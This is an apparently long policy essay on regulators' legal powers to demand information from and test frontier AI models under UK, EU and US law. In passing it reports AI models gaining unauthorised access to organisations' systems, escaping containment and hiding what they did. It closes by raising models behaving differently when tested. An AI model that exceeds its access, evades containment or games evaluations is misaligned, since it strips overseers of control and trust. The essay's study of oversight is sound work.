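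Standing supervision would suit frontier AI because the industry has so few companies. A small team assigned to each developer could learn its systems before an incident. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could do some of this, but a developer could dismiss them, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that the law should also set deadlines for repairs and consequences for missing them, so that supervisors who know a company well don't tolerate delays.

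Prior approval is the most useful precedent from bank supervision. It would make the developer show that it had tested a model properly, and it would solve much of the problem of refusal, since a developer that withheld access would delay its own product. A regulator could also approve a model with limitations, as the ECB does. It might let a developer sell the model only with a particular biology filter, or only to customers whose identity the developer had checked. If the regulator refused approval altogether, the developer could keep selling its previous model, much as a bank goes back to the standard weights. But the developer would lose sales if competitors in other countries had already released newer models.

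Frontier models would need approval before extensive internal use. EU banks use a credit rating system internally for years before it can affect their capital requirements, but a frontier model can do harm while its developer is the only user. Approval would also have to be quick, because developers replace their models within months. The law would need to define which "material changes" require new approval. Requiring it for every small update would overwhelm the regulator, but a loose definition would let a developer turn an approved model into a different one without further review.

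Backtesting works only for events that are frequent and can be counted. A developer might predict that its agents will exceed their permissions once in every 100,000 tasks, which would mean 100 cases over 10 million tasks. If the developer found 150, the excess would be five times the standard error of 10, and within days or weeks the regulator would have good reason to reject the estimate. If it found 60, the agents might be safer than predicted, or the monitoring might be missing cases, since a developer can overlook an agent that hides what it did much more easily than a bank can overlook a trading loss.

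The method is of little use for rare catastrophic outcomes, such as a model helping to cause an epidemic. The closest equivalent in banking is loans that almost never default, for which the ECB imposed cautious figures without waiting for more defaults. An AI regulator could likewise require strong safeguards on a model until the developer had good evidence that they were unnecessary.

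## Whether these powers already reach AI developers

Legislators granted each of the powers described so far for a particular purpose, which limits how regulators can use it. A bank supervisor, for example, can question a lender about any model that affects the lender's safety, but not about whether that model could help start an epidemic. In the UK, a company that receives an order made for a purpose the power was not granted for can ask a court to quash it. Several of these powers apply to companies that build frontier models, but mostly through a product such as a search engine or a chatbot.

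### The CMA and Google's AI products

The CMA can send an information notice to any AI developer, designated or not, if it considers the information relevant to one of its digital markets functions. Those functions concern competition, and include deciding which firms to designate, setting rules for their conduct and checking whether they comply. The CMA could ask OpenAI how many people in the UK now put questions to ChatGPT that they used to put to Google, because that affects Google's market power. It could not use a notice to find out how well ChatGPT answers questions about virology, because that is not relevant to competition.

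The CMA can use its powers to supervise tests and enter premises only when a developer faces designation or a breach investigation.

On 10 October 2025 the CMA confirmed that Google has strategic market status in general search. The designation covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of search. It excludes Google's Gemini assistant. The CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review because the market was changing, and that it could amend the designation after a consultation. Google builds all three products on its Gemini models, so the CMA's closest supervision covers a model's answers in AI Mode but not its answers to the same questions in the assistant.

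There is no public sign that the CMA has since brought the assistant into the designation. It has mostly treated AI assistants as competitors that Google might shut out. In September the CMA (2026) updated its proposals for letting people choose their search provider on Android phones and in Chrome. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android* reports that Google would have to offer AI assistants as well as search engines, because people increasingly use services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity to look things up. Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, reported on 5 November that the CMA had imposed two other requirements on Google search but had not decided on this one. If it goes ahead, the duty will fall on Google, and OpenAI would gain a place on the choice screen.

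### When a chatbot falls under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service that the Online Safety Act covers: those that let users share content with each other, those that search more than one website or database, and those that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these is outside the Act, however many people use it.

Even when a chatbot is covered, Ofcom can't regulate everything it produces:

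| What the chatbot produces | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| An answer based on a search of several websites | Duties on illegal content and on protecting children |
| An image that one user shares with others on the service | The same duties |
| Pornography | Age checks |
| Any other reply that comes only from the model and stays in a private chat | Nothing |

When someone asks a chatbot about methods of suicide, the Act applies to what the chatbot finds by searching the web, but not to an answer based on what it learned in training. The user may not know which kind of answer they received.

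### What the Grok investigation showed

In early January 2026 people were using the Grok account on X to make and share sexualised deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened an investigation on 12 January and sent X binding information requests the following week. Ofcom could move quickly because X is a social network and the images were spreading among its users.

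But xAI, the company that develops Grok, also offers it as a standalone service, where it could produce the same illegal images. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate their creation there, because a chatbot that makes an image without searching the internet or letting users share it is generally outside the Act. It could only consider whether standalone Grok was publishing pornography without proper age checks.

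Ofcom continued to demand answers from xAI. Its *Power to require information* allows this because the permitted purposes include research and reports on online safety as well as checking compliance. Ofcom's power to require remote viewing is narrower. It covers companies that provide regulated services and a few closely connected to them, but not everyone who holds relevant information.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. This method would give Ofcom only black-box access to the public version of the model.

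The results so far are modest. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without age verification could see restricted pornography on X in some circumstances, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making any finding, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months it had not reached even a provisional decision about the deepfakes. Nothing Ofcom has published suggests that it ordered X to test Grok.

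### Parliament's plan to cover more chatbots

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers make regulations extending the Online Safety Act to the chatbots it does not cover, but they have not yet done so. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the 2026 Act defines "AI services" widely, as internet services that can produce AI-generated content, in whole or in part.

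On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use this power. It is asking which services to cover, including image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, and what their providers should have to do. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), a Reuters report, says the proposals would create a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers intend to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Until those regulations take effect, Ofcom's powers have the same gap as in February.

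The regulations could give Ofcom powers to gather information from AI services, possibly including remote viewing and compelled tests. But ministers can use the new power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist certain serious crimes. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes these as risks to "UK users". That wording fits a chatbot that encourages its user to self-harm, but it fits an engineered epidemic poorly because most of the victims would never have used the chatbot.

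A service based abroad would also need links with the UK. People in the UK must be able to use it, and there must be reasonable grounds to believe that illegal content from it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The first condition rules out unreleased models.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone further with an existing law, the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, reports that OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold of 45 million.

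OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for an annual audit, give vetted researchers access to data and publish an archive of the advertisements it has begun to show in ChatGPT. The designation also allows the Commission to demand explanations of algorithms and inspect premises.

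It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as one of the search engine's "related systems", whose risks OpenAI must assess. They add that it might not, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. Even if the chat function falls outside these duties, they expect the risk assessment to cover how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources, which depends partly on its training.

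If the Commission accepts the wider reading, it could ask how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, including those about self-harm or elections. Under the narrower reading, OpenAI could limit its answers to conversations that involve a search, and the Commission would face much the same division that stopped Ofcom over Grok.

The threshold creates another gap. The full set of duties applies to a chatbot with 50 million monthly search users in the EU even if its model is mediocre, but not to the developer of the world's most capable model if it sells that model only to a few thousand businesses. The number of users is a sensible measure of how far a platform can spread misinformation, but it doesn't capture the risk that a single person with the right model might be able to carry out a biological attack.

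### Banks and their suppliers

Bank supervisors have only indirect power over AI developers. If a developer won't share details of its model, supervisors can object to a bank's use of the model, but model risk rules don't let them order the developer to explain it.

In the UK, the critical third parties regime could bring some AI developers under direct supervision. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the supplier, demand information from it and commission a skilled person's report. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any company a year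 after the regime began, and urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance.

Suppose four large banks used one developer's model to screen payments for fraud. An outage could delay millions of payments, so if the Treasury had designated the developer, regulators could make it test how quickly it would restore the service. They might also examine how it protects the model against hackers, since an attack could interrupt the service. That could bring them close to examining the security of the model's weights, which also matters for biological risk. But they could supervise only the service the developer supplies to banks, not everything else its models can do.

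### Testing an unreleased model for help with biological weapons

Suppose an American developer has finished training a new model, and its engineers have begun using it at work. In six weeks, the company plans to add the model to its chatbot, which searches the web and has millions of British users. A UK official wants to know whether the helpful-only version would help a novice make a biological weapon.

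The CMA has the most suitable power, because it can order a specified test and section 69 doesn't exclude unreleased products. If the developer were Google and the model were meant for AI Mode, the CMA could order a test of whether the model favours Google's own shopping service. But the biology test has nothing to do with competition, and the official could not have the CMA add biology questions to a competition notice, because the CMA can only require information it considers relevant to its own functions.

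**Ofcom** might be able to do more. The chatbot is a search service, so its provider must assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to the service's design, and replacing the model probably counts as one. Ofcom could demand that assessment before the launch and might order a test to check it. The test could include some biology, because it is a terrorism offence to collect or view certain information that would be useful to a terrorist. But the duty concerns what users might find through the search function, while the official wants to know what the model can do from its own knowledge with its safeguards removed. If the developer cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own engineers, Ofcom would lose these powers over it.

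The regulations planned for 2027 could let Ofcom examine replies that don't involve a search. An unreleased model would still have no British users, except perhaps the developer's own staff in London. The Online Safety Act already exempts search and social services that a business provides only for internal use, and ministers could exempt internal AI tools in the same way.

The official cannot use the **Digital Services Act**, because only the Commission and national authorities in the EU can. The Commission would be in a somewhat better position if the chatbot were ChatGPT. OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, including threats to public health and public security, before it adds any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The Commission could ask to see that assessment, but it would have no express power to order a new test. The duty to assess risks would also not apply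 to a model that OpenAI used only internally.

**Bank supervisors** could question a British bank that had early access to the model, but the bank would know nothing about the model's virology capabilities and would have no helpful-only version to hand over. If the Treasury had designated the developer as a critical third party, regulators could demand information from it directly, but only about the services it provided to financial firms.

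A British official would need the developer's permission to test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement, so the developer could decline, or offer only a few days of black-box access to a version that still refused dangerous requests. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power written specifically for general-purpose models, but a British official can't use it.

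### Extending an old remit or creating a new power

The main argument for extending an existing regulator's remit is speed. Ofcom already has investigators, powers to fine companies and criminal penalties to protect the information it collects. Ministers can bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act without waiting for another bill, and the UK government argues in its memorandum that duties similar to the existing ones give companies certainty. Chatbots and web forums can also cause some of the same harms, such as encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, so it makes little sense to have different regulators for the two.

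Critics object that the UK's new power lets ministers rewrite an Act of Parliament by regulations. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes one critic who saw the use of such wide-ranging powers as the problem. The government replies that the power has a limited purpose and that Parliament must approve any regulations. However, Parliament normally has to accept or reject regulations as a whole, so MPs who liked the duties but thought the testing powers too weak could not amend the regulations.

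A regulator whose remit is extended also keeps the weaknesses of its existing powers. Griffiths told the House of Lords committee that even an interim order to disrupt a service requires nearly as much evidence as a full one, and suggested giving Ofcom a new power to make a provider act immediately in urgent cases. A regulator that learned three days before a launch that a model had a dangerous ability would need a power like that, and would need to be able to use it even if the developer had not broken any rule.

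A separate power could apply to the model itself, regardless of who uses it or which product it ends up in. Legislators could make the power depend on the model's capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it, and allow tests before the developer's own staff start to rely on the model. They could give the power to people who know how to test for biological risks and have the security clearance to read the results. None of the existing regulators was set up for that work, though any of them could hire specialists.

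The drawbacks of a separate power are delay, cost and overlap. A new regulator would need time to recruit scarce experts. One company could have to give similar documents, in different formats, to Ofcom for its chatbot, the CMA for its search engine and the new regulator for the model behind both. Legislators could reduce the duplication by letting the regulators share information, and save time by giving the power to an existing organisation such as the AI Security Institute.

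Extending Ofcom's remit is the better way to address harms that reach people through a chatbot they use, and the UK should not delay the extension while it debates frontier models. But it would not help the official in the example. To let Ofcom order the biology test, Parliament would have to drop the requirements that the product be a service, that people in the UK be able to use it, and that the risk come from illegal content or a listed crime. That would amount to creating a separate power, even if Parliament wrote it into the Online Safety Act.

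## Access powers written for frontier models

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model and run its own tests on it. The Commission may not need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas British officials do. The US has no federal power of this kind. American states require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and three proposals in Congress would go further.

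### What developers allow by agreement

Two government bodies do most of the official testing of frontier models outside the EU's system: the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Neither can compel a company to do anything.

Only some of the terms are public. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement didn't specify how deep the access would go or how long it would last. The UK government has published memoranda with several developers, but these are broad promises of cooperation with no legal force.

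OpenAI gave more detail in September 2025. It had given the UK institute access to helpful-only versions of its models, unpublished details of how its safeguards worked, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, so that the institute could test the safeguards against biological misuse. The institute could also have particular safeguards switched off to find weaknesses in the others. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

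This access went deeper than anything the CMA or Ofcom can clearly demand, and it worked quickly because both sides wanted the same result. Such access is less dependable when they want different things. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Most of the big developers had still not given the UK institute that access by the following April, Politico reported, and the institute could only ask again.

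### The information request

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties.

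Enforcement normally starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline.

Article 91 is narrower than the CMA's information notice. The Commission can send a request only to the provider of the model concerned, whereas the CMA can send a notice to anyone. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the Commission could ask the developer for its records of the attack but couldn't use Article 91 to get the hospital's. The article also doesn't expressly let the Commission make a company generate new information or run a specified test, as the CMA can.

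The second gap matters less than it would in the UK, because the Commission can do the testing itself.

### When the Commission can test a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

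The second ground doesn't require a suspected breach or an unsatisfactory answer to an earlier request. An official could use it to investigate whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, since that is a systemic risk. Neither the CMA's remit nor Ofcom's covers that question.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert", including about a risk the office has overlooked. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel must support an alert. The panel can also seek information through the Commission if a third of its members authorise it. According to the European Commission, it appointed the members in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms, and most of them work in academia.

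Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This resembles the CMA's practice of sharing draft test notices, but the AI Office can skip the dialogue if a developer might use the time to prepare.

### How deep the access goes

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The phrase leaves plenty of room for argument, and the Commission has since filled in the details. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) dates from 20 July and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include:

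- the model's weights;
- its source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using the model;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and potentially more.

The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify what it wants in a formal decision. The developer must then ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" the evaluation.

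For the biology question, a decision might require the helpful-only version, the ability to fine-tune it, and access within five working days. It could also set a minimum speed, since the Regulation lets the Commission specify performance, latency (the delay before each reply) and throughput (how many queries the system handles in a given time). Evaluators sending 100,000 queries would finish in under three hours at ten a second, but would need 69 days if the developer limited them to one a minute.

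The biggest difference from the UK powers is that Commission staff or their appointed experts can operate the model themselves, whereas officials from Ofcom and the CMA can at most watch a company employee do it. Operating the model lets them type a question, read the reply and decide what to ask next, as elicitation requires.

The Regulation leaves three practical matters open. It doesn't set a minimum length for an evaluation, so each decision will have to allow enough time. It doesn't specify who pays for the computing power. And "access to model weights" could mean working on the weights at the developer's premises or taking a copy, although the requirement that access be appropriate should favour keeping them on the premises.

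### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a developer to disable any logging that would track the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Neither the CMA nor Ofcom has a similar express power.

Uuk (2026) supported the provision in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. A developer who could see the Commission's questions might adapt the model to them. The power also helps a regulator reuse its test questions.

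CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the power removed. It argued that developers need logs to detect intruders, and that switching them off conflicts with the AI Act's requirement to protect models with systemic risk. This objection is serious because if nobody records who opened the weights during an evaluation, someone could steal them during that time without leaving a trace.

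A developer could record when an evaluator logged in and how much data left the server, without recording the questions or replies. This would give both sides most of what they want. Because the Commission can disable logs only "to the extent necessary", it should accept this arrangement where it works. It would still have to check that the developer had switched off all other logging, perhaps by inspecting the hosting infrastructure.

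### Who the experts are

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without a further selection procedure, so a team could start quickly. The FCA in the UK uses its panel of skilled persons in much the same way. Unlike skilled persons, the Commission's experts do not work under a contract with the company they examine.

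To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It weighs these factors, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

Uuk found the criteria too narrow because they leave out research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards. Until August 2028, he would let experts come straight from AI companies as long as they ended their current ties. After that, he would exclude anyone who had a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous year. He also wanted to bar experts from joining a developer for 12 months after an evaluation, but the final Regulation has no such ban.

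CCIA Europe had the opposite worry about members of the scientific panel, whom the Commission can appoint directly. A scientist who voted to alert the AI Office about a model may not be the best person to test whether the alert was justified. The Commission could instead choose members who did not take part in the alert.

### What changed after consultation

The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS. The responses from Uuk and CCIA Europe, along with Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, show what the draft contained:

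| | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' level of access | The Commission could request all of it | The Commission can request all of it, and isn't limited to it |
| Logging | Developer may have to "disable and remove" it | Developer may have to disable it |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Each expert must declare them |
| Developers' objections to an expert | No formal route | Reasoned objections allowed |
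| Real-time data feeds | Commission sets the method | Commission may first invite the developer to suggest another |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

Most of these are small procedural concessions to developers. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to respond to preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases.

Developers lost on the main issue, the depth of access. CCIA Europe called the draft "clearly disproportionate" and said that employee-level access went far beyond similar EU laws. It wanted API access to be the preferred method and any access to the model to be a last resort. The final text allows, if anything, broader access. CCIA Europe was right that the AI Act allows an evaluation only when information is insufficient, but that condition applies only to compliance checks, not to investigations of systemic risk.

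Uuk didn't get everything he asked for either. He wanted the Commission to state that its access covers versions of a model without safeguards, but the final text doesn't mention them. A developer's safety staff normally work with such versions, so the text's reference to employees' access should cover any that exist. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer create one. Uuk's proposal to publish summaries of the findings also failed, so the public may never learn that an evaluation took place.

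### Refusal, fines and interim measures

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access to a model, ignores an information request or answers one misleadingly. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence, whereas a firm under the CMA's rules sometimes could.

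| | Commission (AI Act) | CMA | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a test | Insufficient information on compliance, or an investigation of systemic risk | Relevance to a digital markets function | Relevance to an online safety function |
| Who operates the system | Commission staff or appointed experts | Normally the company | The company |
| Deepest access | Weights, internal state, at least everything employees have | Test results, with supervision only after non-compliance | Test results and remote viewing |
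| Warning | Set in each decision | Usually a draft notice | Often a draft notice, with at least 7 days for remote viewing |
| Maximum fine for refusal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million |
| Penalties for individuals | None | Fines | Fines or prison |

Uuk pointed out that although the draft referred to daily fines, neither it nor the AI Act set out when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final Regulation has the same omission. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a single fine of up to €600 million for refusing access. It might prefer to pay the fine if it were worried that a test would keep its best model off the European market.

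The Commission could still respond by keeping the model off the market. Under the new Regulation, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including a ban on making a model available. It can do so only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The UK has no equally direct power over a dangerous model, since Ofcom has to go to court to disrupt a service.

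But interim measures only partly solve the problem of a developer refusing access. The Commission could argue that withholding access is itself an infringement, yet it would still have to show an urgent risk of serious damage, which is hard to do without the test the developer has refused.

Interim measures may also be open to challenge. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act allows them only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and that a regulation meant to set out procedures can't add a new power. The argument has some force, because the two articles on which the Commission based the Regulation concern arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and neither mentions interim measures. But Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a court rejected the interim power, it would probably be in an urgent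 case, because the Commission can use the power only in urgent cases.

### The first four months

The Commission has used the first of these powers but, as far as the public knows, not the others. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Unlike the Digital Services Act, Article 101 of the AI Act has no exception for companies that ignore a simple request.

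The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, put the number of recipients at more than 30, though the Commission hasn't published a list.

A narrower set of requests followed in October about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to disclose every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and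 what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

These are sensible questions, and the word "every" is useful because it means a company can't describe only the incidents that have already reached the press. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

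The Commission has talked about stronger measures than it is publicly known to have taken. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told journalists in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal proceedings could open in December or January. There is no public sign that the Commission has demanded access to any model under Article 92.

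That restraint doesn't prove the power is weak, because logs and staff messages are better evidence of a past incident than new tests are. If the replies are inadequate, the Commission will also have met the condition for evaluating compliance.

### Staff and secure facilities

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each developer that reportedly received a request, although only a few of them make the most capable models. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help, including tests for biological and cyber risks.

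A team of this size could probably run a few thorough evaluations a year with outside help, but it could not keep up with every new version of every frontier model. Neither the Act nor the Regulation makes the developer pay for an evaluation, so the AI Office can't expand its capacity at the companies' expense, as UK regulators can with skilled persons.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has its own facility that could safely hold a frontier model's weights. The AI Act requires the authorities to protect information they obtain with adequate cybersecurity measures, and the new Regulation extends that duty to outside experts. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft ignored this duty. Since the Commission's confidential decision against X became public, developers have had reason to ask for more than a general promise of protection.

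The AI Office is also considering longer stays by evaluators inside companies. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what the evaluators should be able to see, such as internal-only models, training data and incident records. It also asks on what grounds a developer could redact the evaluators' reports, which the outside researchers at OpenAI had to settle by agreement.

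### Models that never leave the company

The hardest legal question is whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The answer affects the Commission's first big case. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

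The text of the AI Act gives developers a good argument that it doesn't cover models that are not yet on the market. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Huxiu's commentary notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers.

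Andrš argues that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house. The Act's preamble partly supports this view. It treats a developer's own model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service, and "putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU. The preamble exempts purely internal processes, but only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might well be essential to it.

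A model on its way to release is an easier case. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and that the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which they may learn before training ends. So the Commission could plausibly demand access to a model six weeks before its European launch, although the courts haven't yet tested that reading.

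If the developer never intends to release the model, the Commission's position is much weaker. Bloomberg's sources, as reported by Stanciuc, suggested that the Commission could instead treat the summer's incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That might support a fine, but it would not clearly entitle the Commission to test the internal model. A developer could also restrict the model to its staff in California, so that nobody used it in the EU. Legislators could remove the doubt by applying Article 92 to any model above the computing threshold whose developer sells another model in Europe.

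### What American law requires

American states have dealt with internal use more directly, but they require reports instead of access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 gives officials no right to test the models themselves to check those assessments.

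New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

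Illinois comes closest to requiring outside access. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits resemble those under the Digital Services Act and will have similar strengths and weaknesses. Their usefulness will depend largely on whether auditors test models themselves or mainly check that the company followed its own framework.

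At federal level, companies made voluntary commitments in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president, which might be embarrassing or costly, but it would not break a law.

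### Three proposals in Congress

Congress is considering three proposals that would give the federal government a stronger role. As Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. They would get access to models in different ways:

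- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is closest to bank supervision.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as EU banks need approval for the models behind their capital requirements.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. Evaluators could describe what a model can do, but would have no fixed standard against which to judge it.

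Approval and resident evaluators would complement each other. Approval gives a developer a strong reason to cooperate before a launch, but it alone would not give regulators access to a model that the company keeps for its own engineers. Resident evaluators could see that model if the law gave them access to internal systems. They would also be on site when the company started using it, whereas the Commission would first have to find out that the model existed and then issue a decision.

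Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until July 2028.

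## Why a valid test of a platform algorithm can fail on a frontier model

Evaluators with legal access to a frontier model's weights and months to study them could still wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Tests of search rankings, social media feeds and bank models mostly rely on four assumptions that can all be false for a frontier model: the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, one run of a fixed test shows what it can do, its failures are common enough to be counted, and it does little harm before customers get it.

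### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

US regulators used to measure a new car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that tracked the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the laboratory test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

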